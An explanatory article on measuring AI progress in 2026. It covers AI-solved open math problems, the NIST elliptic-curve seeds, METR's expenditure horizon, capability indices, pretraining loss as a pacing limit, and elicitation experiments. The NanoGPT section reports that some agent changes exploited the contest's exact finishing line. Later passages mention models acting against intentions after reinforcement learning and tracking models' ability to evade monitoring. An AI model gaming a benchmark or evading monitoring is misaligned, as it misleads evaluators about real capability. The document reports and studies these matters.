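A large gain in mathematical ability should mean that open problems are solved faster. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results that included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

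A fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which sometimes take only a clever search to find. The share was a quarter for human results over the past decade, so AI doesn't seem to be good mainly at finding counterexamples.

Developers may have aimed their models at the 100 most-mentioned problems, which are not a random sample of mathematics. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by importance, estimated by having language models compare them in pairs. According to *On mass-produced math* by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), a single OpenAI release in October included proofs for 90 of those 500. The wave of proofs therefore also appears in a ranking that isn't based on counting mentions, though fame is one of ProofAtlas' criteria too.

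### Failures, effort and human help

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade. An internal version of its Astra model had found each solution for under $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. In June, Epoch stopped displaying failed attempts on its website.

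OpenAI did report how many problems it tried for its October release. It posed about 4,000 to an internal model, which produced results on 372, or 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of these results as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems posed. These two rates are far more informative than the count of 372 alone, because a much weaker model could produce as many results from a longer list.

A model can also solve more problems simply because it gets more attempts. Suppose it has a 1% chance of solving any problem each time it tries. One attempt at each of 4,000 problems would produce about 40 solutions, and ten independent attempts at each would produce about 380. Heavy spending probably doesn't explain the October results, since Leech and colleagues put the average cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. One of the most striking, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis,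 did not come from the standard procedure and probably cost much more.

Human help also seems to have been limited. OpenAI obtained almost all of the October results from a single agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them. For the ten summer results, people worked with the model to turn its arguments into papers, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

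Once a problem's solution is public, later models may have been trained on it, so the problem can no longer test them. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warns that people are using up good open problems that are hard to replace. Anyone can invent new ones, such as finding an extremely distant digit of pi, but most are uninteresting, hopeless or too easy.

So far the lists of open problems have kept growing. In Willems's tracker of the Erdős problems, the resolved share rose from 35.5% to 47.2%, but the number unresolved still went from 640 to 645 because the database gained 229 problems. Evaluators can also reuse a solved problem by giving it to older models that finished training before the solution appeared and have no web access. If the older models fail with the same budget and prompt, the newer model's success is good evidence of a gain.

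### The elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 an internal Claude model solved a puzzle that would not have come up in routine requests. The puzzle concerned a set of elliptic curves, which are mathematical objects used in digital signatures. The US standards body NIST adopted the curves in 2000 and published a "seed" with each one, a string of 20 bytes that determines part of the curve's equation. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes the leading theory, that an NSA employee had made the seeds by scrambling a joke phrase about deserving a raise.

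*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the model the problem without mentioning that theory, and it found the answer in under 30 minutes. The NSA had produced the seeds with an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, confirmed this with his own program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). Six starting times account for ten published seeds. The starting time for P-256, one of the best-known curves, was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

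The answer also makes a backdoor much less plausible. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or about 2²⁶. If the NSA could have picked any of those seconds, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds that followed, it had about 2³⁰ choices. The best-known proposal for hiding a weakness needed about 2⁷⁰ choices. Valsorda still can't explain why the NSA skipped about half of the valid seeds.

No benchmark could have included this question with an answer key, but the answer was easy to check because a wrong theory would almost never reproduce even one 20-byte seed. We can't tell from this success when models became able to do this. Earlier models might have found the answer if someone had asked, especially without the misleading story about a phrase.

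### Whether discoveries have accelerated

A company can publish only its successes, but it has less control over the total number of discoveries in a field. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) therefore looked in public records for changes in the pace of discovery, taking January 2026 as a possible turning point. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

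Disclosures of security flaws had risen sharply. The yearly rates for the first three rows below assume that each project kept up its pace for the rest of the year.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026, up to | 2026 yearly rate ÷ 2025 | Credited or linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8.3 | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 10.9 | at least 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 | 11% |
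| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 | 1.3% |

Part of this rise may be due to spending, since Anthropic alone had offered up to $100 million of credits for finding and fixing flaws with Mythos Preview. Many of the new flaws were minor. Of the 15 AI-linked flaws in cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, 12 had the lowest severity rating. One database recorded 45% more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number that attackers had exploited rose only 10%. Attackers often exploit flaws months later, so that gap may close.

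The evidence from mathematics was much weaker in August. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server had nearly doubled since January, but more papers does not necessarily mean more discoveries. METR found only three results obtained with AI on five well-known lists of open problems. By December, the acceleration was obvious from djbinder's count. A short list of very hard problems can be a poor early warning, because models may improve for years without solving any of them and then solve many within months.

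METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic progress. The chess program Stockfish, for example, had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and none of the gains came from AI. METR found the lack of acceleration puzzling, since AI systems had beaten the previous best results on several individual problems. People may have spent less on this kind of work, or language models may be worse at it. Companies may also be keeping their best improvements secret, in which case public records would miss some of the gains that matter most for AI development.

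### The expenditure horizon

On many optimization problems, agents tend to get better results the longer they work, so an agent's result depends heavily on how much it may spend. To account for this, METR has proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people would for the same money. Unlike the time horizon, which depends on whether a model passes or fails each task, the expenditure horizon depends on the size of the improvement and includes the cost of the agent's experiments.

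Suppose people need C dollars of labour for each 1% improvement, so that a budget of x dollars buys them x/C percent. If g(x) is the agent's percentage improvement after spending x, the horizon is the budget x at which

g(x) = x/C

Agents tend to find easy improvements quickly and then slow down. They do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, and the horizon is the budget at which both perform equally well.

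METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Over two years, contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. Two leading contestants estimated that they had spent about 142 hours on six improvements totaling 9.8%. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for other entries and arrived at roughly 16 hours per 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

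METR then started six models from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and had them try to beat it, spending around $10,000 on the longest runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the results. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will seem to improve even if all the versions are equally good. If the measured times of 650 equally good versions had a standard deviation of 0.3%, the fastest would look about 0.9% faster than average.

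The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, meaning that for $3,300 it matched the 1.3% improvement people would have made. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300. By the end of their runs, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% and 50% of those gains, respectively, because some of the other changes exploited the exact finishing line and would not help with other models.

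The dollar figures depend strongly on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing that assumption tenfold changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest cost GPT-5.5 ranks higher. The test is therefore much better at separating these two models from the two that made no real progress than at ranking these two against each other.

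This contest also becomes less useful as a test over time. In earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 remembered improvements that people had published after that record and applied them. Starting from a recent record avoids this, but other AI agents may already have made some of the easy improvements, which shortens the next agent's horizon.

### When AI is cheaper at every budget

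The measure works only if the agent eventually falls behind. Suppose an agent could keep improving a program by 1% for every $1,000, while people needed $2,500 for the same gain. The agent would be ahead at every budget, so the curves would never cross. An evaluator who stopped at $10,000 could conclude only that the horizon, if there is one, is above $10,000. A second agent that needed $100 per 1% would also have no horizon, even though it would be ten times as cost-effective as the first.

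At that point, METR suggests comparing agents by their own cost per 1% improvement, which would still distinguish these two. If agents were cheaper than people at every budget across all the research behind frontier models, AI research would count as automated under many definitions, including those of many AI companies. The models METR tested were far from this on NanoGPT, with horizons of at most a few thousand dollars, compared with the estimated $250,000 of labour people had put into the contest. Stronger models have since appeared.

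## Combined indices and pretraining loss

Stronger models can still get better results in contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, but each contest covers one narrow skill. A capability index is broader because it combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text and needs no benchmarks. In 2026, OpenAI's loss suddenly began to fall much faster, while two leading indices kept rising about as fast as before.

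### How an index outlasts its benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) puts models from different years on one scale. It applies the item-response curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, giving each benchmark its own difficulty and slope.

Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks, so the method relies on overlap. Suppose there are two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1, and three models:

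| Model | Ability | Score on easy benchmark (difficulty 0) | Score on hard benchmark (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| Middle | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Newest | 4 | 98% | 73% |

Suppose evaluators ran the oldest model only on the easy benchmark, the newest only on the hard one, and the middle model on both. With a slope of 1, the logarithm of the odds of success equals ability minus difficulty. These log odds rise by 2 from the oldest model to the middle one on the easy benchmark, and by 2 from the middle model to the newest on the hard one. The newest model's ability is therefore 4 units above the oldest's, although the two have no test in common. Evaluators can likewise keep following progress after a benchmark saturates, as long as some models have useful scores on both the old test and its replacement.

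Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for every other score. The zero point is arbitrary, so GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable. A 10-point gain is half the gap between those two models, which came out about 14 months apart.

Epoch AI gives an uncertainty interval with each score:

| Model | Released | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
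| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7 to 159.7 |

GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 in March 2026, so the best score had risen by about 13 points a year since o3. At that pace, the interval for GPT-5.3 Codex covers between five and six months of progress. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as GPT-5.3 Codex, covers well over a year of progress.

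As with time horizons, overlapping intervals don't necessarily mean that two models are tied, because models that took the same benchmarks share some of the error. Epoch has since moved the index to a Bayesian model, which starts from plausible values for each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and finds the combinations that fit the scores. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. To compare two models, an analyst can count how often one has the higher ability across the plausible combinations.

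### When few hard tests remain

An index can still run out of useful benchmarks. In the example, a rise from 50% to 51% on a benchmark adds 0.04 units to a model's estimated ability, while a rise from 97% to 98% adds 0.42, about ten times as much. A few faulty questions can therefore decide the result when scores are near the ceiling.

As more benchmarks saturate, the best models' scores on a combined index depend mostly on the few benchmarks they haven't nearly solved. If those all test programming, a model that has improved only at programming will appear to have improved in general, while a large gain in biology would hardly change the index.

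Epoch deals with this by adding tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that Epoch had started tracking nine more benchmarks in June and a further 13 since, seven of which feed into the ECI. Epoch also recently added MirrorCode, in which models must rebuild real programs from scratch, working on their own for weeks at a time. The best model scored 56%, which leaves room for a stronger one to score higher. But a new test needs results from older models too. If they all score zero, there is little evidence of where the test belongs on the scale.

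Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called AECI, for its released and internal models. The scores are close to Epoch's but not interchangeable. For example, o3 gets 147 on the ECI and 149 on AECI. METR also has a METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues included in their November report.

### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, looked for acceleration in four measures:

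- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity on a fixed date. A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured the curve's prediction errors over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated this.

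Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, because a company that releases a model every month sets more records than one that releases the same improvements once a year. Epoch therefore prepared the data in four ways, one of which removes this effect by filling in the days between record-setting models with a straight line. All four led to the same main conclusions.

The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a straight line from 2023 onward. The best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. However, several accelerating curves also predicted each measure well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

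A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this kind of work, so progress on it may not have sped up. The test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The other three measures agree, but they are not independent. All of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

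An average across the industry can also hide differences between companies. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models drove the acceleration in the overall ECI that year. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate also roughly doubled.

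METR staff examined that later change while working at Anthropic for over eleven weeks from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. METR also wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

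The result depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

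dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the same graph with different sets of models and found that it also fits well with a large jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a smaller speedup, to about 1.6 times the previous growth rate. The gain by autumn was large on either reading, but the difference matters more for forecasts, because a one-off jump gives no reason to expect another.

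nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. Many people have instead credited AI coding agents with speeding up Anthropic's research. The timing makes nostalgebraist's explanation plausible, since OpenAI's similar acceleration came before agents were good enough to cause it. But an index shows only that models improved, so deciding between these explanations requires evidence about how the research was done.

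### Measuring prediction

During pretraining, a model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. To test it, developers use text that it hasn't seen. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the developers record the probability it gave to the word that actually follows. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

cross-entropy loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

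perplexity = exp(loss)

The natural logarithm, ln, undoes exp. Loss and log-perplexity are therefore the same number, and lower is better.

Suppose the test text is "thank you". A model gives "thank" a probability of 0.1 as the first word, then gives "you" 0.4. Its loss is (2.30 + 0.92)/2, or 1.61, and its perplexity is 5, which means that on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. A better model also gives "thank" 0.1 but gives "you" 0.9. Its loss is 1.20 and its perplexity is 3.3. Real models predict tokens instead of whole words, but the calculation is the same.

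Good prediction also allows good compression. As *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains, Claude Shannon's 1948 work implies that the ideal code uses −log₂ p bits to store something with probability p. The first model could therefore store "thank you" in about 4.6 bits and the second in about 3.5.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, builds on this connection in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most other AI techniques use intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. Progress in compression would then be central to progress in AI.

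Pretraining loss can keep falling long after a model has mastered the easy parts of ordinary text, because other parts are much harder to predict. Almost any model can complete a common phrase, but predicting the next line of an original proof may take mathematical skill. Loss has a lower limit because some text, such as a stranger's phone number, is impossible to predict, but nobody knows exactly what that limit is.

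Nobody has to write test questions or answers either, since the text itself contains the right answer at every step. Developers need only text that the model didn't train on. OpenAI uses its own internal source code (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026).

Developers measure pretraining loss before they train the base model to be an assistant, so it can reveal a gain months before the public uses the model, but it doesn't reflect anything the model learns after pretraining.

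### OpenAI's thirteen models

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onward. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

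These small differences in loss add up over a long text. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 per token makes the correct version of a 100-token passage about exp(100 × 0.15), or 3.3 million, times as probable.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the data for METR, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

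The old rate wasn't steady, though. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly changed for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was close to GPT-4 on this measure. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, was an exception. The average of 0.022 a year therefore combines an early drop with a long plateau, and the ratio of seven depends on how much of each is included. METR later gave a range of four to ten times.

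GPT-5.2 is far more capable than GPT-4, but nearly all of that improvement came from training after pretraining and from reasoning. Pretraining loss would therefore have been a poor way to detect OpenAI's progress for most of the three years between them.

### Why loss began to fall faster

One possible explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that METR should have treated this as the default explanation. According to gw, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining while its researchers kept finding improvements. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said that Spud, a model from about March 2026, combined the results of two years of research. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than its last successful pretraining run had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession.

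Spud appeared just after the change that METR found, which fits gw's account. But the account relies partly on guesses about which models share the same pretraining, and gw admits it may be wrong.

AI may also have started to speed up pretraining research. Pachocki writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one AI has brought to mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests he doesn't think the largest effect has arrived yet. If OpenAI was catching up, the fall in loss should slow once it has applied the delayed research and used the spare computing power, but if AI is driving the change, the fall could continue or get faster. The internal model that METR left out has a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2, so there was no sign of a slowdown by November.

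Better training data could be responsible too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods 3.7 times. Their largest runs were tiny by frontier standards, so the relative contributions of data and methods may differ at OpenAI.

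They also didn't use loss on a fixed text to compare models trained on different data. A model trained on more source code will probably predict source code better, even if it is no better at anything else. If OpenAI's newer models were trained on more code like OpenAI's own, their lower loss on OpenAI's code would make their general improvement look larger than it was.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape may come from how OpenAI made the measurements, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has little test text. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the change. If the text had only 10,000 tokens and the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2, the typical chance error in the average would be 2/√10,000, or 0.02. An error of that size could hide a year of progress at the old rate, but it is only an eighth of the progress made in a year at the new rate. Unrepresentative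 text is a more serious concern, because it could bias every recent model's result in the same direction.

OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have adjusted the figures for this. Suppose GPT-4 divides a passage into 100 tokens, with a loss of 0.91 on each. If a newer model divides the same passage into 90 tokens and predicts it equally well overall, its loss per token is 91/90, or 1.01, which makes it look worse than GPT-4. An uncorrected change could therefore hide some of the progress around 2024, but it came too early to explain the faster fall in 2026.

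### Anthropic's curve and the case against a limit

Pachocki wanted companies to use loss to control the pace of AI development. They could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each could promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he published Anthropic's own loss curve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Ordinary users could not have noticed the gain in the November model, which has a much lower loss than earlier models and scores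 well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's index.

Each company tests its models on its own code, so only the slopes can be compared between companies, not the values. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR says this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That gives some support to gw's explanation, since Anthropic had no long plateau and its pace changed less.

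Kaplan's main objection to limits based on loss is that they ignore reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Epoch's scale, slightly more than the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Loss alone would not have shown this gain. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of it came from reinforcement learning.

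GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show a smaller mismatch between loss and score. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily get around a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that a company could change its training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as strong, for instance by leaving some source code out of pretraining and adding it in a later stage. Companies now want the lowest loss they can get, so the figure is a fairly trustworthy sign of progress, but under a limit they would have a reason to make it look higher.

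His remaining objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

These objections apply more strongly to a limit based on loss alone than to Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements. Kaplan himself wants to track loss alongside a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. One METR employee, speaking personally, considered loss a much better basis for a limit than computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing.

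In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. He studied open-weight reasoning models, whose loss anyone can measure. Among models with equally good pretraining, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the same would be true of them, especially if a limit led the companies to put all their effort into later training.

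Choosing a limit would also require knowing what models can do at each level of loss. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted at what point on OpenAI's graph each ability would appear. OpenAI could tell that breakthroughs in mathematics began at about 0.76 only after they had happened. A sharp fall in loss is therefore good evidence that something important has changed, but other tests are needed to find out what the new model can do.

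### Why the indices didn't speed up too

The capability indices ECI and MCI did not change pace when OpenAI's loss suddenly fell, though they should have if better prediction makes models more capable. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR offered in a research note on 5 December. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

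They suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. One model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and get steadily closer to an answer, while another with the same loss repeats itself or loses track of the problem. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so a model that gets better at using them scores higher even if its loss barely changes. The balance between this skill and skill at prediction has varied among OpenAI's models over time.

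Suppose that in 2025 better use of tokens added 10 points to an index and better prediction added 3, and that in 2026 these figures were reversed. The index would rise 13 points in both years, even though the contribution from prediction had more than tripled.

The explanation fits GPT-4o and o3, whose scores differ greatly despite their similar loss. But it also requires that progress in using tokens slowed at about the time progress in prediction sped up, which would be something of a coincidence. The indices may instead have understated the gain because they had too few hard tests left. Or the newer models may have improved more at predicting OpenAI's code than at anything the benchmarks measure.

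One way to test METR's idea would be to give OpenAI's models hard questions and allow only a few output tokens per answer, too few for written reasoning. If the idea is right, scores on this test should have started rising faster in early 2026, when loss began falling faster.

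## Experiments that try to draw out hidden ability

Elicitation experiments test whether a low score comes from a weak model or from poor use of it. Researchers keep the model the same, or nearly the same, change how they use it, and measure how much its score improves. A large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability, unless the change supplied what the model lacked.

### What each method adds

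Most of the methods in the table come from *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

| Method | What the testers change | Where else a gain could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | The wording, for example by asking the model to plan first or divide up the task | Hints in the wording |
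| Worked examples | The prompt, which now includes similar tasks with solutions | The method shown in the examples |
| Tools | What the model can use, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet | The tool, or an answer that someone posted online |
| Scaffold | How the model works through a task, sometimes with several copies criticising each other | The plan of whoever designed the scaffold |
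| More thinking or more attempts | How much computing power the model may use | Lucky guesses, or the checker that picks the best answer |
| Fine-tuning | The model's parameters, through a little extra training | The training examples |

The source of a gain often doesn't matter when judging danger. If a model can plan an attack when it has internet access, anyone who gives it that access can use it to plan one. The source matters more when judging whether a new model has improved, because a better tool can raise the score of an unchanged model.

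Elicitation can produce gains as large as those from a new generation of models. AISI cites research in which it improved performance about as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would have.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task each time it tries. If it makes ten independent tries, the chance that it fails all of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

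The extra tries help only if someone can tell which one worked. A user who picks one of the ten answers at random is still right 10% of the time. If a checker accepts every correct answer but also a fifth of the wrong ones, a user who picks at random from the accepted answers is right 34% of the time. Someone breaking into a computer has a nearly perfect check, because they can see whether the attack worked, but someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory may need weeks and expensive materials to test each answer.

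The tries also have to be independent. A model with an average success rate of 10% might always solve one task in ten and never solve the others, in which case ten tries at each task would still solve only 10% of them. Nguyen and Fithian's results on METR's tasks suggest that real agents fall between this case and full independence.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, extended this idea to many models. They ran 21 models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks, then calculated the score of a perfect selector, which would send each question to the model most likely to get it right. For the same cost as the best single model, this selector would make 54% fewer errors on average. If it could also choose from several answers by every model and always pick a correct one when there was one, it would make 82% fewer.

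The 54% cut in errors looks less impressive as a change in scores. Across the 16 benchmarks, the average score rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, so the share of wrong answers fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, a cut of 36%. The published figure is higher because it averages the percentage cuts from each benchmark, and the largest cuts came on tests that the best model had nearly solved. A rise from 95.1% to 99.3% on a set of C++ programming problems counts as an 86% cut in errors, while a rise from 40.8% to 49.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder test for agents, counts as a 14% cut.

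Choosing the model with the best record on each question partly means choosing the luckiest one. Fowler and colleagues estimated that this can inflate accuracy by up to 8.7%, and they corrected for it. The 82% figure also assumes a judge that is free and never wrong, which means that guessing can raise the score. If 21 models all guess at random on a question with four options, at least one will be right 99.8% of the time. The study is good evidence that different models succeed on different questions, and a company that could predict which model to use would benefit, but it is not evidence that any one of the 21 has a hidden ability.

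### Comparing methods fairly

Testers who try many prompts can fool themselves in the same way. Suppose they try 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. The best prompt will score about 63% by chance. If they report that score, they will overstate the model's success rate by about 13 points.

The remedy is to develop a method on one set of tasks and measure it on another. AISI has its researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a small pilot study, try a wide range of prompts, and fix glaring failures. They also have to keep test answers from leaking into the practice material and account for differences between the practice tasks and the final ones. They report the methods that didn't help as well as those that did, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

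METR (2024) distinguishes spurious failures, which have little to do with the model's ability, from those that reflect a real weakness. Testers may correct spurious failures even during the final test, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the attempt as a success. They should try hard to overcome real weaknesses on the practice tasks, but leave any remaining failures in the final results. Otherwise they could keep helping the model until it passed everything.

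METR took a similar approach to comparing scaffolds. Critics had suspected that its time horizons were too low because it used simple scaffolds of its own, while companies had put great effort into products such as Claude Code and Codex. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with two models. METR's own scaffolds were ReAct and Triframe. ReAct lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. Triframe has one copy of the model give advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals.

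To see how far chance might explain the differences, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results:

| Model | Company's scaffold | METR's scaffold | Samples in which the company's scaffold did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | ReAct | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Codex | Triframe | 14.5% |

The first result is a tie. In the second, METR's scaffold did better, but the difference is not statistically significant. METR also checked for spurious failures and re-scored some correct answers that its scoring program had rejected for extra spaces or line breaks. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

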